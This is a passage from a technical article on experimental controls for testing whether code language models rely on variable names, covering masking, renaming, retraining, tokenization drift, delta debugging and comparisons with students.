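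Masking random tokens also removes some important ones. The 13 random tokens that serve as a control for the 13 keywords in `twoSum` include about four identifiers on average. The problem is worse for the 47 separators, because 47 random tokens would include about 21 separators. Drawing all 47 from the other 56 tokens would leave little except punctuation. It is simpler to mask 13 of the separators at random and compare the result with masking the 13 keywords. Since a name like `containsKey` may reach the model as several subwords, the experimenter should also match the number of subwords.

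The pattern of deletion matters as well as the amount. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, erased random parts of bird photographs and retrained a classifier on the results. With half of each image missing, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. With 90% missing, the figures were 62% and 5%. Brackets and commas are scattered through a program, whereas the first line of `twoSum`, up to its opening brace, is an unbroken run of 14 tokens. A fair control for deleting that line would therefore delete another run of 14 tokens. Song and colleagues tested only images and note that the effect may take a different form in text.

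Renaming needs a different control, because an experimenter can't consistently rename a random set of brackets and keywords. Similar names, the mildest condition in Face/Off, can serve as that control because they change the same 21 places in `twoSum`. Shen and colleagues added lines when they moved external names, and the dead-code comparison controlled for those lines.

### Several doses

Removing a category in steps, rather than all at once, shows how performance changes with the amount removed. If a model does badly mainly because the input looks strange, the first few masks or placeholders may cause much of the drop. If it needs the missing information, performance should keep falling as more of that information is removed.

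Redundancy complicates this, as Hooker and colleagues showed with artificial data. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, only four of which helped to predict the answer, and those four all carried the same information. When the researchers erased the twelve useless numbers first, accuracy fell early unless they retrained the model, in which case it stayed level until all twelve were gone. A late drop can therefore mean either that the early deletions removed nothing useful or that the same information was still available elsewhere in the input.

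When Shen and colleagues shuffled half of the tokens, GPT-3.5-turbo's summary score fell by about one point. Shuffling all of them lowered it by almost three more. A test that stopped at half would have suggested that order hardly matters. The larger second drop is also some evidence against unfamiliar input as the main cause, because code with half its tokens out of place already looks very unlike normal code.

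For renaming, the dose is the number of names replaced. Some names are more informative than others, as `twoSum` is compared with `i`, so the experimenter should try different sets of names at each dose. The five names in `twoSum` form only 31 non-empty sets, few enough to test them all. Longer programs have too many sets to test, so the experimenter needs to sample them at random.

### Several replacement schemes

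If an effect appears when tokens are deleted but not when they are replaced with MASK tokens, it may come from the deletion itself rather than from the lost information. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from English text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging how two sentences relate and classifying sentiment, and removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Because each method removed the same tokens, any difference in accuracy came from the method.

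The two least harmful ways to remove tokens were setting attention to them to zero and replacing them with MASK. Replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than MASK, and deleting them was up to 4.72 points worse than setting attention to zero. Averaging the predictions over likely replacements was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

The choice of perturbation method alone can produce differences as large as many of those between categories of code. Repeating the experiment with two or three methods requires only extra runs. If keywords matter more than brackets under one method and less under another, the experiment doesn't support ranking one above the other.

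### Retraining on altered code

Hooker and colleagues' control, remove and retrain, can be applied directly to code. The experimenter alters the training programs in the same way as the test programs, then trains and tests a new model. If the new model regains the original score, the task didn't require the removed part, even though the old model's score dropped without it. If the score stays low, the removed part probably held information that the model can't easily get from the rest of the code.

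*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) ranks retraining on altered data among the more defensible checks because it controls for unfamiliar input, but notes that the computation required has confined it to small experiments. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five models for each condition. Outside experimenters usually can't retrain a commercial model from scratch.

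In *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, Chirkova and Troshin (2020) trained small models from scratch on Python and JavaScript code after replacing all user-defined names with placeholders. The models still made meaningful predictions when finding misused variables, naming functions and completing code. The rest of the code therefore contained enough information for part of each task. This result doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary code uses that information when it also has names.

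Chirkova and Troshin also removed duplicates and kept each repository's files together in either the training set or the test set. Files in a repository tend to share names and patterns, and in some common datasets up to 20% of the test examples also occur in the training data. Without these precautions, a retrained model might recognise a copied function and appear not to need its names.

Redundancy can also mislead an experimenter who retrains. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the experimenter masks "great" and retrains, the new model can use "liked" instead and score just as well, even if the old model relied on "great". They therefore recalculate which remaining words matter most after each round of masking and retraining, and then mask those too.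 For code, this could mean hiding the function's name first and then whichever names the retrained model uses in its place.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that retraining tests a different model from the one of interest and can leak the right answer. If the choice of tokens to mask depends on the answer, the new model can learn from the pattern of masks. Masking every keyword avoids this because the rule is the same for all programs, but the masks still show where the keywords were. In Java, a MASK followed by a comparison in parentheses is very likely to be `if` or `while`, and a retrained model could learn to fill it in.

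They instead fine-tune one model so that masked input becomes familiar to it. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. The experimenter can then mask any category of token without retraining the model each time. To check that the masked test inputs are familiar, they compare the model's internal vectors for those inputs with its vectors for randomly masked validation data. This check matters because input with every bracket missing may still be unfamiliar to a model trained on random gaps. Passing it shows only that the test found no difference between the two sets of vectors.

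Hase and colleagues used a similar method, adding a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared, which is good evidence that unfamiliarity had caused most of them. This seems the best compromise for code models small enough to fine-tune, although it still means testing a modified model. Training on damaged code can also teach a model merely to detect damage, as may have happened when Huang and colleagues continued Code Llama's training on shuffled lines.

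### Retraining and prompting in Face/Off

Shen and colleagues tried a milder form of retraining with three small models. They fine-tuned each one to summarise code with the original names, with neutral names, or with an equal mixture of the two. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Names in training | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
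| CodeBERT | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

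CodeBERT scored 19.50 when trained and tested on code with its original names, and 13.75 when only the test code had neutral names. Training on neutral names as well raised the score to 15.83, recovering 36% of the loss. The same change recovered 42% for CodeT5 and 49% for DeepSeek-Coder, so it removed a substantial part of the models' apparent dependence on names.

The 3.67 points that CodeBERT didn't recover are harder to explain. Some may reflect information that exists only in the names, and some may arise because ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference's wording. Fine-tuning is also brief compared with CodeBERT's earlier training on ordinary code, so placeholders may still have been somewhat unfamiliar. These points are therefore not evidence that CodeBERT doesn't use the code's structure.

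But unfamiliarity during fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. CodeBERT fine-tuned only on neutral names still scored higher on code with original names (18.49) than on code with neutral names (15.83). The other two models showed the same pattern. All three models could evidently use informative names that their fine-tuning data lacked, probably because of their earlier training.

Neutral training also raised CodeBERT's score on code with misleading names from 9.84 to 13.83. Mixed training raised it only to 10.37, probably because names were still useful in half of the training examples.

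For larger models, Shen and colleagues changed the prompt instead, which takes few resources and leaves the model unchanged. In one version, they included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. In another, they warned the model that the names might have been altered and instructed it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Scores on code with original names barely changed. With misleading names, the best prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's summary score from 12.76 to nearly 14.08, its score with similar names.

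Shen and colleagues call the reliance on names "entrenched" because no prompt or training set closed the gap, though they add that other methods might. The prompting result only weakly supports that description. Replacing misleading names with placeholders can't restore the original names, so one could reasonably expect it to raise the score only to 14.97, the score for neutral names. The best prompt recovered more than half of the difference between the scores for misleading and neutral names.

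The measured effect of renaming also varies with the prompt. Shen and colleagues tried four combinations of examples with GPT-3.5-turbo in the matching task. Neutral names lowered accuracy every time, by between 5.9 and 9.2 points.

### Changes to the subwords

Renaming also changes the subwords that a model receives. Li and colleagues released TokDrift in October 2025 to measure the effect of such changes. Its 24 rules all preserve a program's behaviour. Six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and eighteen insert a space where the grammar ignores it. In `twoSum`, a naming rule would change only the function's name, because the other four names are single words and `containsKey` belongs to Java's library.

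Li and colleagues applied one rule at a time to 1,546 Java and Python inputs from eight benchmarks, in which models had to fix, describe or translate code. In the description task, the model then had to recreate the program from its own description, so that tests could score every task. The nine models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, had 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. They always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not have caused any difference.

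The main measure counts changes in both directions:

sensitivity = affected inputs whose result flipped between right and wrong / all affected inputs

The flip rate averaged 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Accuracy changed much less, because many of the flips from correct to incorrect were offset by flips from incorrect to correct. Averaged over the nine models, the six naming rules changed accuracy by between −0.85 and +0.32 percentage points. The largest change for any one model was a drop of 2.85 points, when Llama 3 70B received Python names in capitals.

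These figures offer a rough comparison for renaming experiments. New subwords alone could explain a drop of two or three points in one model, but they are very unlikely to explain CodeBERT's 20-point loss in the Face/Off search test. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because placeholders usually change the subwords more than a new capitalization style does.

Li and colleagues also separated inputs where a rule changed the fragments of at least one identifier from inputs where the fragments stayed the same. Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B flipped on 10.57% of the first group and 6.58% of the second. The other two large models showed similar gaps. New fragments may well cause some of the flips, but longer programs contain more identifiers and may also be harder, so program length could explain part of the difference.

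TokDrift doesn't fully separate tokenization from unfamiliarity either. Li and colleagues searched Java code on GitHub and found `()` about 144 million times but `( )`, with a space, only 195,000 times. Every rewritten form that they could count was rarer than the original. A model may therefore do worse on `( )` because it is split into different subwords or because programmers rarely write it.

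A renaming experiment can check the effect of subwords by using several sets of neutral names that the tokenizer splits differently, such as `v0`, `VAR_0` and `variable_0`. If the score falls by about the same amount with each set, the subwords are probably not the main cause.

### Pairs, projects, seeds and multiple tests

Experimenters who test a model on original and altered versions of the same programs should compare the results in pairs. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 programs with the original names and 130 after renaming. Renaming might have made it fail 12 programs it had solved and solve 2 it had failed, or fail 40 and solve 30. Both cases give a net loss of 10 programs, but the first is much stronger evidence of harm. McNemar's test uses only the programs whose result changed, and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split them at least this unevenly. The probability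 is about 0.013 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.29 for both.

The programs must also be independent, or the analysis has to allow for their similarity. Code from one project shares authors and naming habits, so ten functions from it provide less evidence than ten from different projects. If each group contains m items and the correlation within groups is ρ, the usual approximation is

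effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The search experiment with `twoSum` used 7,454 programs that solved up to 1,000 problems, or about seven and a half per problem. If results for programs that solve the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 7,454 programs would provide about as much evidence as 1,760 independent ones. Shen and colleagues allowed for such correlation in their type-prediction test by clustering their confidence intervals by project, since some projects supplied several variables. One way to do so is to resample whole projects at random many times and see how much the result varies.

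Experiments that train models also need several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Hooker and colleagues' five runs on heavily damaged photographs agreed closely, with an accuracy of 63.53% give or take 0.13. But when Madsen, Meade and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times on a synthetic reasoning task, the average accuracy was 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to about 88%. With that much variation, a comparison based on one run per condition could have been misleading. Hase and colleagues resampled both the test examples and their ten trained models, so their intervals reflected variation in both. A fixed commercial model has no training seeds to vary, but the experimenter should still repeat any random shuffles, masks and assignments of names.

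Finally, large experiments produce some apparent effects by chance. TokDrift's 24 rules and nine models make 216 combinations. If no rule had an effect, testing each combination at the 5% level would still produce about 11 false alarms on average. To limit these, Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and applies the strictest limit to the smallest. With three tests, the limits are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

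Shen and colleagues applied this correction within each model in the type-prediction test. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with neutral ones, and the difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.018). But the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 9.8 points, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to larger than most of the losses in that test.

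## What a drop in score, or the lack of one, can show

If renaming the identifiers still lowers a model's score with the controls in place, people commonly draw one of four conclusions. Each needs its own evidence: that the model uses names, that it needs them, that it could do the task with names alone, or that it doesn't really understand programs.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
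| The model uses names | Changing only the names changes its answers, by more than a control change of similar size |
| The model needs names | Its score falls when only the names are missing, and unfamiliar input can't explain the fall |
| The model could manage with names alone | Its score stays high when the names remain and the rest is missing or scrambled |
| The model understands the program | Its answers stay the same when the code changes but the behaviour doesn't, and change correctly when the behaviour does |

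A model can use names even in a task it can do without them. When Shen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B choose between two descriptions of a program, neutral names didn't lower its accuracy, so it didn't need the original names for that task. But misleading names lowered its accuracy by about 25 points, so it did use names when they seemed informative, which a test with neutral names alone would not have shown.

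The first three claims also hold only for the task tested. For example, the findings on punctuation in search are the opposite of those in probes. The fourth claim is much broader, and no single drop in score can establish or refute it.

### Removing names and structure together

A model's score may barely drop when either of two parts of the code is removed on its own, because the model can use the other. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

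| | Structure intact | Structure removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Names intact** | 90 | 87 |
| **Names removed** | 88 | 40 |

Removing the names costs 2 points and removing the structure costs 3. An experimenter who tested one part at a time would conclude that the model hardly depends on either. Removing both costs 50 points. The interaction is the part of the joint drop that the single drops don't account for:

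interaction = joint drop − (drop without names + drop without structure)

Here, removing both the names and the structure lowers the score by 50 − (2 + 3) = 45 points more than the two separate drops combined. Removing the names lowers the score by 2 points when the model can use the structure instead, and by 47 when it can't. Tests that remove one part at a time can't reveal this because they never measure the score with both removed (the bottom right cell).

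An interaction of zero means that the joint drop equals the sum of the single drops, and a negative interaction means that it is smaller. The interaction is negative when a model needs both parts at once, so that losing either one already causes most of the joint drop, or when the score is close to chance and can't fall much further.

GraphCodeBERT showed the same pattern in code search, where replacing three kinds of names together lowered its score by more than four times the sum of the drops from replacing each kind alone.

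A large interaction doesn't prove that two parts carry the same information. Suppose a search model gives the right program a similarity 0.010 higher than the best wrong one, and removing either the names or the structure reduces this margin by 0.006. The right program still ranks first after either change, but removing both reduces the margin by 0.012 and puts the wrong program first. The search score therefore shows an interaction even though the effects on the margin are additive. Reporting the margins as well as the scores would distinguish this case from one where the parts do carry the same information.

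Interactions are also harder to measure than single drops. If the four scores come from separate samples of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is about twice that of one score.

### Names that the rest of the code gives away

If names and the rest of the code carry the same information, a model should be able to work out missing names. Queyrut and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of classes, methods and fields in Java projects. In one example, they gave Qwen a method renamed to `g`, along with the surrounding class and related methods. Qwen restored three of the five hidden names exactly, including the method's name, `isReadable`. Its suggestions for the other two were sensible.

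The average results were much weaker. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovered more names when it saw more code:

| Code shown | Exact matches | Shared words (ROUGE-L) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 9.86% | 24.84 | 54.76 |
| With an outline of its class | 13.50% | 29.72 | 57.65 |
| With the whole class | 15.77% | 33.29 | 59.68 |
| With direct callers and called methods as well | 16.42% | 34.61 | 60.44 |

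BERTScore compares the vectors of word fragments, so it gives credit for related words with different spellings. Wrong answers can also score well above zero. An older tool that never recovered a name exactly still scored 44.60, so a score of 60.44 is less impressive than it looks.

Given code retrieved from the whole project, DeepSeek recovered 32.93% of field names exactly, but only 13.26% of class names and 10.43% of method names. A class name often stands for an idea whose details are elsewhere in the project, so a single method may contain few clues to it.

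DeepSeek may have remembered some of the names from its training data. The projects date from August 2025 to June 2026, and DeepSeek released the model at the end of July 2026 without saying when its training data ends. Qwen and OLMo, whose release or training data predates the projects, recovered at most 8.42% and 6.47% of names exactly, possibly because they had not seen the projects, but they may also be weaker models.

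Library names can also provide clues. In the `isReadable` example, `canRead` and `isDirectory` were still visible, and `canRead` nearly reveals the answer. Queyrut and colleagues also tested 100 renamed methods with their text strings encrypted, their control flow rearranged, or both. Encrypting the strings changed BERTScore by less than half a point. Rearranging the control flow lowered it by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.7 for OLMo, so the models were using some information from the structure. The interaction between the two changes was −0.5 points for Qwen and +1.8 for OLMo, too small and inconsistent to mean much with 100 methods.

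Names therefore partly repeat information found in the rest of the code. The remaining code may be enough for tasks that need only a rough idea of what the code does, which would help explain why neutral names sometimes lower scores only slightly. But a model that can restore a name when asked doesn't necessarily make similar inferences when it searches or summarises code.

### Shrinking a program until the answer changes

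Another way to find out what a model can manage with is to keep deleting code for as long as its answer stays the same. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, did this with delta debugging, a method that programmers use to find the smallest input that makes a program crash. It works as follows:

1. Split the program into two parts and test the model on each part alone.
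2. If one part gives the original answer, keep only that part and start again.
3. Otherwise, delete one part at a time and keep any shorter version that gives the original answer.
4. If neither works, split the program into smaller parts and repeat.
5. Stop when deleting any single remaining token would change the answer.

They tested four small models on two tasks, predicting a method's name from its body and finding a wrongly used variable. The programs often shrank by 90% or more. In one example, Code2Vec, an early code model, had to predict the name `onCreate` for a method from an Android app. The shortest version that still gave this answer was:

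```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The first `onCreate` is the name to be predicted, and the second is a call in the method body. The model evidently needed little besides that call. The remaining code contained nothing specific to Android. It also lacked the word `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method extends one of the same name in a parent class.

As the code shrank, the model's confidence in its answer fell from 1.0 to 0.46, rose to 0.86 after further deletions, and ended at 0.79. Some of the deleted tokens had apparently been lowering its confidence, perhaps because half-deleted words were confusing.

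The surviving fragment is good evidence that the model can succeed with the call alone. But the procedure finds only one sufficient fragment and there may be others, so the result isn't evidence that the model would fail without the call. If a model could recognise `twoSum` either from its names or from the subtraction and table lookup, delta debugging might delete the lookup and keep the names, or the reverse, depending on which deletion it tried first. In the invented example with an interaction of 45, delta debugging could make either part look like the only one that matters.

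In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied the method to models that detect security flaws. They added a requirement that the shortened programs still compile, and used a separate bug-finding tool to check whether the original flaw was still there. More than 85% of the programs could be shortened without changing the model's prediction of "vulnerable".

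Recall, the usual measure, is the share of flawed programs that a model identifies. It was in the high 90s, but fell to around 60% when Suneja and colleagues counted only the programs whose shortest version still contained the flaw. In the remaining cases, the model still called the shortened code vulnerable after the flaw was gone.

If a model still classifies a program as flawed after delta debugging has removed the flaw, that is more direct evidence about understanding than a drop in score, because the model's answer stayed the same when the correct answer changed. But the model might have detected the flaw in the full program and also responded to some accidental feature of the code, which delta debugging could leave in place. The result therefore shows that the model can give the same verdict without the flaw, but doesn't show that it failed to detect the flaw in the full program.

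The models also made the opposite mistake. One example program writes to position 78 of an array with only 69 places. When Suneja and colleagues shortened the condition `b < a` to `b`, the program still had the same bug, but a model that scored 99 on the standard test changed its prediction to "not buggy".

The models in both studies were small and are now obsolete, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method needs only a model's answers, so in principle it also works with current commercial models. Its main drawback is that it is slow. *Diet Code Is Healthy* reports that the tool built by Rabin and colleagues took hundreds of hours to process 10,000 functions, while DietCode took two minutes. DietCode is faster because it chooses tokens by their attention weights, an indirect measure, instead of testing the model's answers. Rabin and colleagues found that attention only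 partly matched the tokens that survived shrinking.

### What attention and hidden states add

Attention weights show how a model mixes information between tokens, but not whether that information affects its answer. Researchers can use them to choose what to perturb, but the weights alone don't establish even the weakest of the four claims.

The conclusions also depend on which attention weights are counted. Earlier studies had ignored weights below 0.3, and Anand and colleagues found that this excluded more than 99.5% of all weights. The remaining weights matched the syntax tree well, but largely because they linked each token to the next one, which usually belongs to the same part of the tree. With a threshold of 0.05, attention captured 30–40% of the relations in the syntax tree and about half of the links that show how values pass between variables.

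Anand and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal vectors, known as hidden states, could be used to tell how a keyword and an identifier were related. Using vectors from CodeT5's last layer, they correctly identified 86% of the pairs that belonged to the same small part of the syntax tree and 80% of those that didn't. Accuracy was lower for exact distances in the tree, at 78% for tokens two steps apart and 48% for tokens six steps apart.

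They conclude that code models fail to encode relations between syntax and identifiers, but this is too strong for CodeT5, whose hidden states contained a good deal of this information, though not the finer distinctions. Their method also grouped the vectors into more clusters than there were categories, which suggests that no linear rule separates the categories. A linear probe could therefore miss information that the model has.

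The larger models that Anand and colleagues tested captured fewer of these relations than the smaller ones, although the larger ones perform better on benchmarks. They suspect that large models rely more on memorised code and shortcuts. It is also possible that attention and hidden states, measured this way, are a poor guide to what a model can do.

### Choosing the right operator in rewritten code

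Anand and colleagues argue that models can't follow a program's flow if a keyword such as `if` is only weakly linked to the condition after it. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* tested a similar idea earlier, in 2023, on two of the same models, and its result was more favourable to them.

The researchers hid a comparison operator in Java code and asked the model to restore it. They then rewrote the code so that it did the same thing but needed a different operator. They made two kinds of change:

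- **Swapping the operands.** In the loop of `twoSum`, `i < nums.length` would become `nums.length > i`.
- **Swapping the blocks.** `if (a == b) return x; else return y;` would become `if (a != b) return y; else return x;`.

The figures are percentages of correct answers. "Both" means that the model restored the right operator in the original and in the rewritten version.

| Change | Model | Original | Rewritten | Both |
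|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks swapped | RoBERTa | 48.12 | 29.01 | 1.88 |
| | CodeBERT | 84.64 | 63.65 | 59.04 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 87.97 | 68.34 | 65.19 |
| Operands swapped | RoBERTa | 52.57 | 12.95 | 10.40 |
| | CodeBERT | 93.47 | 87.97 | 86.83 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 95.32 | 92.14 | 90.66 |

The last column matters most. A model that always chose the most common operator would score 0 there, because swapping the blocks always changes the right answer. RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, scored close to 0, while the two code models scored far higher.

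Replacing local variable names with placeholders such as `var1` lowered GraphCodeBERT's score for both versions only slightly, from 65.19% to 64.64% with swapped blocks and from about 90% to 86.11% with swapped operands. The model hardly needed local names for this task. The experiment kept function names, so it doesn't show how the model would perform without any names.

However, GraphCodeBERT did better on familiar conditions. It got both versions right in 84.90% of the block-swap cases where both conditions occurred in its training data, but in only 53.11% of those where neither did. The model might also have learned common patterns without understanding the code. For example, code that follows `x == null` often creates a new object, while code that follows `x != null` often uses the existing one.

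Such a pattern could be very local, but the model seems to have used more than the next few tokens. Given only the ten tokens after the operator, it got both versions right 30.71% of the time, less than half its score with the whole function. It could evidently connect a condition to the code it controls, at least in common cases, so weak attention between keywords and names doesn't rule out that ability.

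The study also compared the embedding of each program with those of two altered copies. Both copies had swapped blocks, but only the first had its operator changed to keep the program's behavior the same. The second copy shares more text with the original, so surface similarity alone would place it closer. On average, CodeBERT instead placed the first copy 28% closer to the original than the second.

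### Whether names affect competent readers

Many renaming experiments assume that someone who really understood a program would be unaffected by its names. Researchers can check this by asking people to predict what a whole program returns, with and without renaming, which is a more demanding test that models can also take. If the assumption is false, a model's drop in score after renaming is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the program.

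*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026) compared small language models with the 50 computer science students from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. Both groups worked on the same 20 short functions, ten in JavaScript and ten in Python. Four of the code versions form a two-by-two design, with names either kept or made uninformative and control flow either kept or flattened. Flattening cuts a program into blocks and adds code that controls the order in which they run. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and its last column applies the interaction formula to them.

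| Reader | Original | Neutral names | Flattened | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 1.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 3.6 |

The other five models scored below 25% in every version, too low to show much. For the readers in the table, the two losses were roughly additive, with no sign of a large hidden dependence. But flattening only disguises the structure, so a patient reader can still recover it. Even the "original" version gave the functions a neutral name, such as `myFunct`, so the experiment leaves out what is often the most informative name. The models' scores are averages over many prompts, some of which limited the length of the answer or added distracting material, so the scores understate what the models could do with a good prompt.

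The students' response times don't support the assumption, although their accuracy fell by less than two points with neutral names. They took about 140 seconds on average to answer a question about the original code, and roughly a minute longer with changed names. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones, perhaps because those students had stopped trusting the names and traced the code.

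The models showed little of this extra effort. On a separate set of 50 functions, they averaged 911 tokens of reasoning before a correct answer with the original names and 925 with neutral ones. An experiment that records only accuracy would miss the extra effort, which is the main effect of names on people.

The students' average also conceals a large difference between the two languages:

| Functions | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names |
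|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 43.3% | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| Python | 37.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |

Neutral names halved the students' accuracy in JavaScript and seemed to improve it in Python. Each accuracy figure is based on 47 to 67 answers. The fall in JavaScript is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise in Python could be. Each language also had only ten functions, so the contrast may be due more to these functions than to the languages.

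Small numbers also weaken the finding that experts scored higher with misleading names than on the original code, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison counts students with more than a year's experience in the language as experts. They gave 17 correct answers out of 42 (40.5%) on the original code and 15 out of 27 (55.6%) with misleading names. No model showed such a rise, and the researchers take this as a sign that experts reason about structure in a way that models don't.

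The models trained to reason step by step tended to do worse on the same tasks as the students, with rank correlations in accuracy of 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models without this training showed almost no correlation with the students. This is modest evidence that the reasoning models and the students had trouble for similar reasons, though long or complicated functions would probably be harder for any person or model that follows the code step by step.

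With misleading names, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B lost 12 points overall and the students only 2.4, but this gap doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to the model. It comes mostly from Python, where the model lost about 5 points and the students gained more than 12. In JavaScript, misleading names hurt both about equally, with the model falling from 58% to 38% and the students from 43% to 26%.
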